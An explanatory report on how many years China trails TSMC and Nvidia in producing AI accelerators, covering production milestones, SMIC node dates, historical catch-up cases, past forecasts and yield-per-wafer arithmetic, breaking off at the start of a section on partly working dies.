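# How Quickly a Rival Can Reproduce Leading-Edge AI Chip Production

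## What has to be reproduced, and how to tell when it has been

An AI accelerator is a packaged chip built for training or running AI models. The supply of the most capable ones depends on very few firms. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures their logic. Three companies supply their memory (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States), and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print their finest features. China has firms at every stage, but all of them are some way behind. How many years behind they are matters for export controls, industrial policy and forecasts of how much computing power each country will have.

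The quantity to estimate is the *replication time*, the number of years between the leader reaching a stated production milestone and the rival reaching the same one. People often leave the milestone unstated, but the answer depends heavily on it. TSMC began producing "7 nm" chips in 2018, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. SMIC is China's leading foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others). Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, date its first 7 nm shipments to about 2022, and Huawei put a second version of the process into a flagship phone in late 2023. The gap is therefore about four years if the milestone is first shipment, and about five if it is use in a flagship phone. If SMIC must make the chips on Chinese lithography machines, the gap is eight years and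 still growing.

### From design to finished package

Engineers first lay out an accelerator's billions of transistors in specialised design software. Nvidia leads in accelerator design. Its main Chinese counterpart is Huawei, whose design arm HiSilicon designs the Ascend accelerators and Kirin phone processors; Cambricon is a smaller rival. American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence dominate the software, and Huawei cannot buy from them, but it has shipped several generations of chips using Chinese tools. Design is probably not China's main constraint. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, identify the next stage, manufacturing, as the more immediate constraint.

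A foundry builds the design onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It lays down a film of material, prints a pattern on it, etches away what the pattern leaves exposed, and cleans and measures the result. It repeats these steps dozens of times, layer by layer, then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. Among foundries, TSMC had revenue of $122 billion in 2025, and SMIC had about $8 billion in 2024.

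Lithography is the printing step. A machine shines light through a patterned plate called a mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light and hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and each contains more than 100,000 components. ASML has 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines and all of the market for EUV. The Chinese toolmakers are SMEE, founded in 2002, which has sold its machines mostly for packaging work, and Yuliangsheng, a much younger firm with ties to Huawei. In July 2026, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026), identified a third, the state-owned Aishengna, which has taken in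 teams from both.

A factory without EUV can still make dense chips by multipatterning, which means building one layer in several passes because a single exposure cannot resolve it. Ahmad and Wagner cut up a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's newest process, N+3, and measured it under an electron microscope. They infer that SMIC prints a set of lines 128 nm apart, coats the sides of each line, and removes the original line, leaving two thin walls. Repeating these steps on the walls gives four lines for every one printed, 32 nm apart. Each extra pass adds cost and another chance of misalignment between layers. SMIC needs this quadruple patterning for its lowest layer of wiring, whereas TSMC's comparable N6 process needs only double patterning.

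N+3 also shows that a node name, the label for a generation of manufacturing process, doesn't give the size of a chip's features. N+3 is a 7 nm process, but its transistor gates repeat every 57 nm and its tightest wires every 32.5 nm. Those wires are closer together than the ones in the chips Intel currently ships on its far more advanced 18A process, which repeat every 36 nm. Ahmad and Wagner make this comparison in their title, then call it cherry-picked. Transistor density is a fairer measure. They put N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre and TSMC's N6 at 108 million. The research group Epoch AI gives 224 million for TSMC's N3P, the process used for Nvidia's Rubin accelerators.

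Some dies always fail, and yield is the share that work. It falls steeply as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei seems to have designed around this. Its 2025 accelerator, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and TSMC reportedly made many of the dies used in these chips. The Ascend 950 of 2026 relies much more on SMIC, and its two dies are about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies.

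A logic die is of little use without fast access to data, which high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides. HBM consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed beside the logic. China's main producer is CXMT, followed by a smaller firm, XMC, and both are only beginning to make HBM in quantity. Packaging then joins the logic and memory on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon that carries thousands of short, dense connections. Because a single logic die cannot exceed about 850 mm², designers now put several in one package; Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large ones to eight stacks of HBM. TSMC also leads in packaging, with a process called CoWoS. Huawei depends on Chinese suppliers for this work. A package that fails at this late stage wastes good logic dies and scarce memory.

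China is behind the leading edge partly because of policy. In 2019 the United States pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and export controls have kept every EUV machine out since. In October 2022 Washington broadly restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and it later extended those restrictions several times. China can still buy some older equipment, and it accounted for roughly 16% of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026.

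### Five milestones

"China can make it" can mean at least five things:

1. **A working sample.** Someone has produced a chip, or a machine, that functions.
2. **Volume production on imported tools.** Factories turn out commercial quantities with foreign equipment, whether newly bought or stockpiled.
3. **Volume at a sustainable yield and cost.** Enough dies work, and cheaply enough, that the producer can keep expanding without someone covering a loss on every chip.
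4. **Volume on domestic tools.** The factory gets the same output from Chinese equipment, lithography included.
5. **Parity with a moving frontier.** The rival's current accelerators match what the leader is selling in the same year.

The milestones may not be reached in this order. If Western governments stopped companies from servicing imported machines, SMIC might have to switch to domestic machines long before those produced decent yields. The stages of the chain also progress separately, so Chinese logic can be at the second milestone while Chinese HBM is barely past the first. A finished accelerator reaches a milestone only when the slowest stage does.

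The long-standing claim that "China can make 5 nm chips" is too vague to test until "5 nm" is defined. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), by the chip teardown firm TechInsights, identifies N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology and finds it "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a successor, N+4, could match TSMC's 5 nm density, but they describe it as theoretical. No publicly examined Chinese chip is therefore 5 nm in the strict sense, and there is a chip to test the claim against only if "5 nm" is defined loosely enough to include N+3.

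The loose claim is true at the first milestone, a working sample, but samples prove little. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines an electron-beam machine from Hangzhou that local officials said could draw lines 8 nm wide. That precision may well be real, but the machine draws its pattern point by point, while a lithography scanner projects a whole pattern at once. It therefore suits research and mask-making but is too slow for factory production. Even the right kind of machine can take years to get from sample to production. ASML had what could fairly be called pre-commercial EUV tools from 2006, but chipmakers didn't begin commercial production with EUV until 2019. China's EUV prototype, which Reuters reported in December 2025, has reached only this first milestone.

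The claim also holds for the second milestone, at least for phones. Huawei sells the N+3 chip in its Mate 80 series, and Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026) reports the company's count of 100 million products shipped with Kirin processors since 2023, most of them presumably made on the older N+2 process. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates, conservatively in its view, that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below was 45,000 wafer starts per month at the end of 2025 and will rise to 60,000 in 2026. Any reasonable definition of volume production would include that output. SMIC reached it with ASML's immersion DUV machines, many of which it had stockpiled before the restrictions took effect.

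Accelerators are harder to judge. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so Huawei's 2025 sales figures are poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do. Success with phone chips also doesn't carry over easily to accelerators. The Kirin 9030 die measures about 140 mm², roughly a third the area of one Ascend 950 die, and a smaller die is more likely to be free of defects.

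The claim starts to fail at the third milestone. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) repeated an industry rumour that SMIC's 5 nm wafers would cost up to 50% more than TSMC's and yield a third as many working dies. Assuming equal numbers of dies on each wafer, a working die would cost up to four and a half times as much. The rumour is third-hand and predates the first N+3 phone, so it is weak evidence, but better evidence also suggests that SMIC's yields are low. The AI Futures Project says that SMIC has apparently not yet reached a viable yield at 5 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* repeats Bloomberg's report of a roughly 20% yield for Cambricon's largest dies, even on the more mature N+2.

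This milestone is the hardest of the five to judge, for two reasons. Chinese buyers who cannot freely get Nvidia's best chips may pay for poor yields for years, with the state making up the difference, so a firm's survival does not show that its costs are sustainable. New processes are also expensive for everyone. TSMC's gross margin fell to 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, still high for a manufacturer, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to growing shipments of 2 nm chips. High costs in the first year therefore don't show whether a process will be sustainable. It is more useful for a forecaster to choose a target yield for a die of a given size and track whether SMIC approaches it from year to year.

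The claim is false at the fourth milestone. Aishengna has delivered its first five immersion DUV machines, and DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that factories are now validating them for 28 nm work. About 20 more are planned for 2027. By comparison, China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024. The Straits Times quotes a source who expects the new machine to need further testing and considers it far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan point out that having a handful of tools is different from having tools that maintain their yield, alignment and speed over thousands of wafers.

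A company's announcement may not show whether its chips were made with domestic equipment. In September 2026 Huawei declared a new phone chip free of American-made components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*), which would be just as true if the chip came from a factory full of Dutch and American machinery. Some Chinese sources are much more exact. The AI Futures Project translates a proposal in which Chinese academics and industry executives call for a "self-controlled" production system at 28 nm, "stable production" at 14 nm, and only the "trial operation" of a fully domestic line at 7 nm. These goals represent three different levels of achievement, and none of them is for 5 nm.

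TSMC has never met the fourth milestone either, since it buys its lithography machines from ASML, so there is no leader's date to count from. The sensible convention is to measure the lag from when TSMC reached volume production on the node in question to when a Chinese factory does the same with Chinese tools.

Parity is even further off, because a rival that reached 5 nm tomorrow, with good yield and domestic tools, would only match where TSMC was in 2020, when it began making 5 nm chips commercially. TSMC began mass production at 2 nm in the last quarter of 2025, and TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that five factories were due to start ramping up that process in 2026. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, reports that the generation after next, A14, should enter volume production in 2028.

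Parity can be measured against TSMC's newest process or against Nvidia's accelerators. TSMC's newest process is the more demanding target, but Nvidia's accelerators, which usually use a slightly older process (3 nm for Rubin), are the more relevant comparison for AI. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is about four years behind. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, due at the end of 2026, has roughly half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in late 2028, with performance close to that of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. If Huawei keeps to that roadmap, its chips will improve several times over in those two years, but it will still be four years behind Nvidia.

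## Taking a first estimate from earlier attempts to catch up

The simplest way to estimate replication time is to subtract the date the leader reached a past milestone from the date the rival reached it. SMIC has brought four generations of advanced process into production since 2019, which provides a short record to measure. Most of the work is making sure both dates refer to the same achievement.

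SMIC's 14 nm process is the easiest case because SMIC and TSMC both announced theirs. TSMC calls its comparable process 16 nm and began volume production in the second quarter of 2015, according to KitGuru's *TSMC begins shipments of chips made using 16nm FinFET process tech*. SMIC followed in the third quarter of 2019, according to DIGITIMES's *SMIC scaling up 14nm chip output*, a lag of four and a quarter years. But SMIC's volume was small at first, and it reported that 14 nm chips brought in 1% of its revenue in the last quarter of 2019. SMIC did not report reaching its target of 15,000 wafers of capacity on its advanced lines until its review of 2020. TSMC was making iPhone processors at 16 nm in 2015 and must have had at least that much capacity by the end of the year, so the lag in reaching that capacity was about five years.

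The table repeats the subtraction for the later processes. N+1, N+2 and N+3 are the usual labels for three successive versions of SMIC's 7 nm technology.

| SMIC process | SMIC's date | TSMC process | TSMC's date | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | Volume production, Q3 2019 | 16 nm | Volume production, Q2 2015 | 4¼ |
| N+1 | In production, July 2021 | 7 nm | Volume production, Q2 2018 | 3¼ |
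| N+1 | In production, July 2021 | 10 nm | Production ramp, Q4 2016 | 4¾ |
| N+2 | Phone on sale, Q3 2023 | 7 nm | Phones on sale, Q3 2018 | 5 |
| N+3 | Phone on sale, Q4 2025 | N6 | Volume production planned for end of 2020 | About 5 |
| None so far | – | 5 nm | Volume production, Q2 2020 | 6½ and growing |

### How the milestone changes the answer

SMIC never announced N+1, the process behind its first 7 nm chip. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported finding it in a bitcoin-mining machine, and the news spread in July 2022. Estimates that SMIC's chip came about four years after TSMC's count from that date. But SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* cites the machine's maker, MinerVa, as saying that production started a year earlier, in July 2021. TSMC says it began its own 7 nm volume production in the second quarter of 2018, which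 makes the lag three and a quarter years.

This figure understates SMIC's lag. The mining chip measured only 19.3 mm², and mining chips repeat one simple calculation with very little memory on the die. TechInsights thought the process might lead to a "true 7nm process" with the compact memory cells that most processors need. Analysts also disagreed about which TSMC process to compare it with. TechInsights found many similarities to TSMC's 7 nm, but Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, pointed out that N+1's gates and key wires have the same spacing as in TSMC's 10 nm process, and that its fins are further apart. TSMC began ramping up 10 nm production in the last quarter of 2016, so comparing N+1 with 10 nm instead of 7 nm adds a year and a half to the lag.

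N+2 is the better test of 7 nm, and it became public in a Huawei phone. According to Ahmad and Wagner, Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers before the export controls and among the first to use its 5 nm process. After that ended in late 2020, Huawei had to use Qualcomm processors limited to 4G in its flagship phones. In late August 2023 it began selling the Mate 60 Pro with its own processor, the Kirin 9000s. TechInsights took the phone apart within days. The die measured 107 mm², 2% larger than the Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made for Huawei at 5 nm, and its features were finer than SMIC's 14 nm but coarser than 5 nm. Unlike the mining chip, the Kirin 9000s was a complete phone processor. *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* calls N+2 the most advanced process TechInsights had found at a Chinese foundry that could support such a processor.

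Chinese state media declared Huawei's Mate 60 Pro a victory in the technology war with the United States, according to TechCentral's *Teardown of Huawei Mate60 Pro shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). Manners (2024), in *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*, quotes US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as saying that the chip was "years behind" and that the controls were working. The dates fit both accounts, because SMIC had moved forward a generation while Huawei had gone back one, to a process that TSMC's customers had been selling in phones since 2018. Raimondo was right that the chip lagged, but "years behind" is too vague to show by how much.

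N6 is the fair comparison for N+3 because the two have similar transistor densities. TSMC planned to have N6 in volume production by the end of 2020, and Huawei's Mate 80 phones arrived in late 2025, so SMIC was about five years behind when it shipped N+3. A year later, N6 is six years old and SMIC has shipped nothing denser. A lag therefore needs a date attached to it, because it keeps growing until the next process arrives and then drops.

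The gap looks much wider when measured by output. By the third year of its 7 nm process, TSMC had shipped more than a billion working dies to dozens of customers. Huawei took roughly three years from the Mate 60 Pro to reach 100 million Kirin products. This is a rough comparison because SMIC also makes other 7 nm chips, but a tenfold difference is large enough to allow for considerable error. For AI, where total computing power matters, an output milestone is more useful than a first shipment.

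None of these dates helps with dating production on domestic tools. In *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*, from TechInsights, Abt explains that a teardown reveals a chip's materials, structures and dimensions but not which machines made it. The title of a later TechInsights piece, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, is therefore misleading, since SMIC lacked only the most advanced Western equipment.

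### Whether the lag is growing

If N+1 is compared with 7 nm, SMIC seems to have narrowed its lag by a year and then fallen almost two years further behind. With Jones's comparison, the lag grows from 4.25 years to 4.75 and then to 5, where it stays. This pattern is more believable, and it suggests that SMIC roughly kept pace, losing slight ground, through the nodes that TSMC reached by 2020.

Extending this pattern to 5 nm would be a mistake, because the early lags measure how fast SMIC can copy a process on machines it already owns. TSMC reported that more than 95% of the tools for its 7 nm process were compatible with those for 10 nm, and SemiAnalysis observed that SMIC could make 7 nm chips with almost all the equipment it already used for 14 nm. But at 5 nm TSMC relied on EUV machines, which SMIC cannot buy.

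SMIC's N+1, N+2 and N+3 processes arrived about 26 months apart, which gives a rough idea of when to expect N+4, the process that may match TSMC's 5 nm density. Ahmad and Wagner expect the step to N+4 to be harder than the last one and probably to take longer. If so, N+4 will not arrive before 2028, and the lag at 5 nm density will be at least seven and a half years.

Huawei's newest phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, shows how a product can narrow the gap with its rivals even when the process used to make it does not improve. It went on sale in September 2026 and consists of two dies stacked face to face. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on photographs of the dies, cites one analyst's view that SMIC made the logic die on N+3 and the memory die on the older N+2. It also cites the research firm Bernstein, which thinks the chip cuts Huawei's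 lag behind Apple in phone processors from about four years to three.

Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, reports Huawei's claim of 55% more transistors per unit of area on the same process node. Ahmad and Wagner caution that Huawei's densities count the transistors in every layer of the stack but only the area of the package beneath it, so adding a second die raises the figure even if the process has not improved. Each of the two dies is about as large as the single die of an earlier Kirin, so every finished chip takes about twice as much wafer. Huawei can accept this in its most expensive phones, the only ones that have the chip, but a country short of advanced wafers will find it harder to do the same for hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

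### Catching up with foreign help

Other countries' attempts give a wider range of times. South Korea's is the most encouraging for a follower. Samsung entered the market for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, in 1983. Its first chip, a 64-kilobit DRAM made under licence from the American firm Micron, came several years after the leaders' versions. In 1992, about nine years after entering the market, Samsung took the lead by developing the first 64-megabit DRAM.

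South Korea's chipmakers had a great deal of help catching up. According to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024), the state funded most of the country's semiconductor research through the 1980s and pushed its conglomerates towards more advanced products. Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai formed 22 technology alliances with foreign firms between 1983 and 1985 alone. Each also bought companies in the United States, which gave them direct access to American engineers and technology. Japanese firms shared much less because they expected the Koreans to become competitors.

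Taiwan took far longer to reach the leading edge. In the mid-1970s its government set up a public pilot plant with technology from the American company RCA, and later transferred the plant's know-how to private firms, including TSMC. TSMC opened in 1987 and took the lead in logic only around 2018, about forty years after the work with RCA began. It could make money for decades by manufacturing other companies' designs on processes that were good but not the best, whereas a memory maker sells a standard product and needs costs close to the leader's to survive. The longer time therefore doesn't mean that logic is four times harder than memory.

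Japan's Rapidus is trying to catch up much faster. It was founded in 2022, when Japan's most advanced logic factories were at about 40 nm, and it set out to go straight to 2 nm with a process from IBM. It has an EUV machine from ASML and large subsidies. In July 2025 it showed working 2 nm transistors, and its target for mass production is 2027, which would put it only about two years behind TSMC. It has yet to show that it can produce large numbers of chips at a good yield. Even if Rapidus succeeds, SMIC could not copy its method, which depends on a partner willing to share a finished process and on a machine that ASML is not allowed to sell to China.

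Problems with multipatterning delayed Intel's 10 nm process by about three years, even though Intel had the tools, the money and more experience than anyone. Intel originally planned the process, which has about the density of TSMC's 7 nm, for around 2016. By 2018 it had put the process off until 2019 because of poor yields with multipatterning, according to a trade blog post, aldfinancials' *TSMC ramps 7nm and details technology* (2018). SMIC now depends on the same technique. Intel did eventually ship these chips in large numbers without EUV, so its experience is a reason to expect long delays from SMIC at this density, but not failure.

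These cases are too few to average, and they leave out most of the failures. GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018, and Taiwan's UMC stopped trying to follow TSMC beyond 14 nm at about the same time, although both could buy whatever equipment they wanted. An average of completed attempts will be too short because it excludes companies like these that never caught up. China should also be counted among the long attempts. Goldberg and colleagues note that its efforts go back to the 1960s and have achieved much less than its neighbours' efforts, despite very similar policies.

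Their explanation is access to technology. Korea, Taiwan and Japan were American allies, and American firms were willing to share. China sought joint ventures from the 1980s onwards, but until the 2010s its home market for chips was too small to give it much bargaining power. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that had built a semiconductor industry without substantial foreign technology. Forecasters therefore have no earlier case of a country doing what China would have to do to make advanced chips entirely on its own machines.

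Some of the differences favor China. SMIC is following a path others have already shown to be possible, and it gained much of its expertise while it could still buy foreign equipment and hire engineers from TSMC. It also has customers with few alternatives. The historical cases can't show how much these advantages offset the loss of EUV, so they are better used to check an estimate than to produce one. Someone who predicts that SMIC will match the leaders in three years, for example, is predicting a much faster catch-up than Samsung managed with open access to American technology.

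### How forecasts about SMIC have fared

The most accurate public statement came from SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, in a resignation letter that he wrote in December 2020 and later withdrew. According to Tech Wire Asia's *While the US gathers allies, China silently achieved semiconductor breakthrough*, he said that his team of 2,000 engineers had finished developing 7 nm technology and could begin trial production in April 2021. MinerVa's chip was in production by July 2021. SMIC's guidance on 14 nm was also close. An earlier story linked from AnandTech's *SMIC Begins Volume Production of 14 nm FinFET Chips* gives a target of the first half of 2019, which SMIC missed by about a quarter.

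The mining chip surprised the public more than it surprised people in the industry. Clarke wrote in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that people in the industry had fully expected it, because customers had long been sending SMIC finished designs for the process. Such designs are a useful early sign of volume production, which usually follows a year or so later.

Statements that measured the gap in generations have also held up. *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* (Manners, 2022) put SMIC "a couple of nodes" behind in July 2022, when TSMC had been making 5 nm chips for two years and was months from starting 3 nm. *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* (LaPedus, 2025) put SMIC at least two to three generations behind in mid-2025, which was also about right. But generations are a poor measure of time because they vary in length. TSMC took about two years to go from 7 nm to 5 nm and about three from 3 nm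 to 2 nm.

Forecasts of a limit on SMIC's progress have done worse. Abt expected in 2022 that SMIC's 7 nm capacity would be very limited. That may well have been true then, but by 2025 an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, quoted by LaPedus, put that capacity at about 20,000 wafers a month, and SemiAnalysis's estimate for the end of that year was more than twice as high. In July 2022 SemiAnalysis judged that SMIC could probably not get beyond 7 nm without EUV. This forecast is still literally correct, because N+3 belongs to the 7 nm family, but it was less helpful as guidance because SMIC went on to make much denser chips within that family.

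The largest published estimate of China's lag comes from Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive of ASML. In October 2024 he said that existing restrictions left China "10 to 15 years behind" in advanced technology, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ASML chief sees US pressure building for more China restrictions* (2024). SMIC was then selling chips comparable to those TSMC had made in 2018, so the figure was about twice the actual lag for chips already in production. Fouquet may have meant something other than current production, since he tied the same number to the ban on EUV exports and used the future tense in a Dutch interview reported by Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. The figure could still be right as a forecast of how far behind China will end up without EUV, or as a comment on lithography machines.

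At the other extreme, Hutcheson (2025), the vice chair of TechInsights, forecast in *The Chip Insider®* in June 2025 that Huawei would catch up with the West by 2031. He assumed that Huawei had just reached 5 nm, would need seven quarters for each further node and would gain a quarter on its rivals every time. At that rate, closing a gap of five years would take twenty nodes, or 35 years. The seven-quarter pace would actually close the gap faster than that, because TSMC has slowed down. Starting from 5 nm in mid-2025, Huawei would reach 3 nm in early 2027, 2 nm in late 2028 and the equivalent of TSMC's A14 in the third quarter of 2030. TSMC expects to produce A14 in 2028, so Huawei would still be about two years behind.

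The starting point was also wrong. LaPedus reports that TechInsights, Hutcheson's own firm, examined the processor in a new Huawei laptop and found that it was made with N+2, not the rumoured 5 nm process. TechInsights found that even N+3, which appeared about six months later, fell short of commercial 5 nm. SMIC's recent processes have come nearly nine quarters apart, not seven. To be on Hutcheson's schedule, Huawei would need a 3 nm chip in the next few months.

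Hutcheson gives two reasons to expect Huawei to speed up. The first is that copying a known solution is cheaper and faster than inventing it, which SMIC's history supports. The second is that research costs less in China, so Huawei's $25 billion research budget buys what $93 billion would in America. That conversion is nearly double what standard price comparisons between the two economies would give, and low Chinese salaries don't make imported machines any cheaper.

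The extrapolation gives a very different result when it starts from N+3 and uses SMIC's actual pace. N+4 would arrive in early 2028 and N+5 in mid-2030. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+5 could reach about 164 million transistors per square millimetre, at much greater cost than the leaders pay. Epoch AI gives a density of 224 million for N3P, which TSMC has produced since 2024. On this path, SMIC would still be more than six years behind in 2030. To catch up by 2031, China would therefore need its own EUV machines in production well before then, and Hutcheson regards those as "just a matter of time".

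## Calculating how many working dies a factory produces

Published figures for SMIC's capacity are given in wafers, but the number of finished accelerators is what matters for AI. The conversion takes only a few lines of arithmetic, and the result depends heavily on die area. Much of the apparent disagreement about SMIC's yields comes from people quoting figures for dies of very different sizes.

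### How yield falls with die area

The simplest method assumes that chip-killing defects land on the wafer at random, each independently of the others. If the defect density is D per square centimetre, a die with an area of A square centimetres has AD defects on average. The probability that it has none, and therefore works, is

Y = exp(−AD)

Epoch AI uses the Poisson yield formula to compare phone chips with accelerators. It starts with Huawei's Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone processor that SMIC makes on N+2, and assumes, without a measurement, that 70% of the dies work. Since 137 mm² is 1.37 cm², the defect density is −ln(0.70) / 1.37, or about 0.26 per cm². At that density, a 400 mm² die would average 1.04 defects and have a yield of 35%, while an 800 mm² die would average 2.08 defects and have a yield of 12%.

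A shortcut for finding the yield at a different die size is to raise the known yield to the power of the new area divided by the old. Doubling the area squares the yield, so 0.35 becomes 0.12.

Real defects tend to cluster. A scratch or a patch of contamination can put a dozen defects on two or three neighbouring dies and leave the rest of the wafer clean. A die with six defects is no more useless than a die with one, so for the same average density, clustering means that more dies survive. The negative binomial formula includes this effect:

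Y = (1 + AD/a)^(−a)

The negative binomial yield model lets the defect density vary across the wafer around its average, D, and averages the Poisson yield over that variation. A small value of the clustering parameter, a, means strong clustering, and as a grows the result approaches the Poisson yield.

With a = 2, a moderate amount of clustering, the defect density has to be refitted to 0.285 per cm² so that the phone die still yields 70%. The yield is then 41% at 400 mm² and 22% at 800 mm². The two formulas agree for the phone die because both were fitted to it, but their yields at 800 mm² differ by almost a factor of two.

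Some losses don't depend on area. If a misaligned layer or slow transistors ruined 10% of dies whatever their size, random defects would account for only the rest of the phone chip's losses. The defect density would fall to 0.18 per cm², and the Poisson yield at 400 mm² would rise to 43%. Both corrections raise the estimated yield, so a plain Poisson extrapolation from a phone die to an accelerator is probably somewhat pessimistic. But the extrapolation also assumes that both chips use the same process. The Ascend 950 uses N+3, which is newer than N+2 and harder to make, so its defect density may well be higher.

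### From wafers to finished accelerators

A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough in principle for 177 dies of 400 mm². Rectangular dies waste some space at the round edge, however. A common approximation for the number of complete dies is

N = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the die's area, in millimetres and square millimetres. This gives 143 sites for a 400 mm² die. At a 35% yield about 50 of them work, and since each accelerator needs two, one wafer provides enough for 25 accelerators. A factory that starts 10,000 wafers a month would produce dies for about 3 million accelerators a year. With clustering, the figure is 29 per wafer, or 3.5 million a year.

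Dividing the number of working dies by two gives the number of accelerators only if the manufacturer tests the dies first and pairs good ones with good ones. If it paired them without testing, both dies in a pair would work only about 12% of the time, and a wafer would provide 9 accelerators instead of 25.

Packaging then causes further losses. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages for Huawei's older Ascend chips succeed. At that rate, output in the example falls to 20 accelerators per wafer, or 2.4 million a year.

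These are annual rates for a factory running steadily, and a new production line takes a long time to reach them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. If a new line started 10,000 wafers a month from January, its first accelerators would appear in September, and it would deliver only about a third of a normal year's output by the end of December.

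The delay may also explain why sources disagree about when Huawei began making the Ascend 950PR, the version of the Ascend 950 for the early, calculation-heavy stage of running a model. Epoch AI puts mass production in the first quarter of 2026, whereas Tom's Hardware expected full-scale shipments only in the second half. Both could be right, because wafers started in the first quarter would become finished processors between September and November.

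### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

Huawei's earlier dies were very large for a process with many defects. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reports on die photographs of the Ascend 910B, the 910C's predecessor. The 910B's logic die measured 665.61 mm² and had 25 cores, whereas the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made, had 32 cores in 456 mm².

The table applies the example's defect density to four die sizes. The last column multiplies the number of working dies by the area of each die, which is a rough guide to how much computing power a wafer provides.

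| Die area | Sites per wafer | Yield, Poisson | Yield, clustered | Working dies, Poisson | Working silicon, Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 70% | 321 | 44,000 mm² |
| 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 41% | 50 | 20,200 mm² |
| 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 26% | 14 | 9,400 mm² |
| 800 mm² | 65 | 12% | 22% | 8 | 6,500 mm² |

With two dies per accelerator, shrinking each die from 665 mm² to 400 mm² raises the number of accelerators per wafer from 7 to 25. This exaggerates the benefit, because each accelerator then has 40% less logic silicon. Working silicon per wafer is a fairer measure, and it slightly more than doubles. If defects cluster, it rises by about two thirds.

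Phone chips do better still, which fits SemiAnalysis's September 2025 report that SMIC gave relatively little of its capacity to Ascend dies because smaller phone processors made more business sense.

Small dies have less of an advantage when a process has fewer defects. At 0.1 defects per cm², a 665 mm² die would yield 51% and a 400 mm² die 67%, and the smaller die would provide only 40% more working silicon per wafer. This helps explain why the large design was tolerable while TSMC was supplying much of the silicon. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. When Huawei had to rely on SMIC, using a large die reduced output much more.

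A denser process accounts for part of the reduction. Ahmad and Wagner found that one phone processor core, almost unchanged in design, shrank by about 22% between N+2 and N+3. If a 665 mm² accelerator die shrank by the same proportion, it would measure about 520 mm². Huawei must have cut the remaining 120 mm² by changing the design or leaving something out.

The 400 mm² figure is approximate. If the die were 450 mm², the example would give about 19 accelerators per wafer instead of 25. Sources also disagree on how many dies the Ascend 950 has. According to a report reposted on the forum SemiWiki, the 950DT, the version with faster memory, has four dies, whereas Epoch AI counts two. Epoch AI also describes a purported image of the 950PR that shows two logic dies flanked by what look like input/output dies, so the count of four may include those.

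### Selling dies that partly work

So far, we have assumed that a single defect ruins a die. But an accelerator consists largely of identical cores, and if a defect falls in one of them, the manufacturer can switch that core off and still sell the die.

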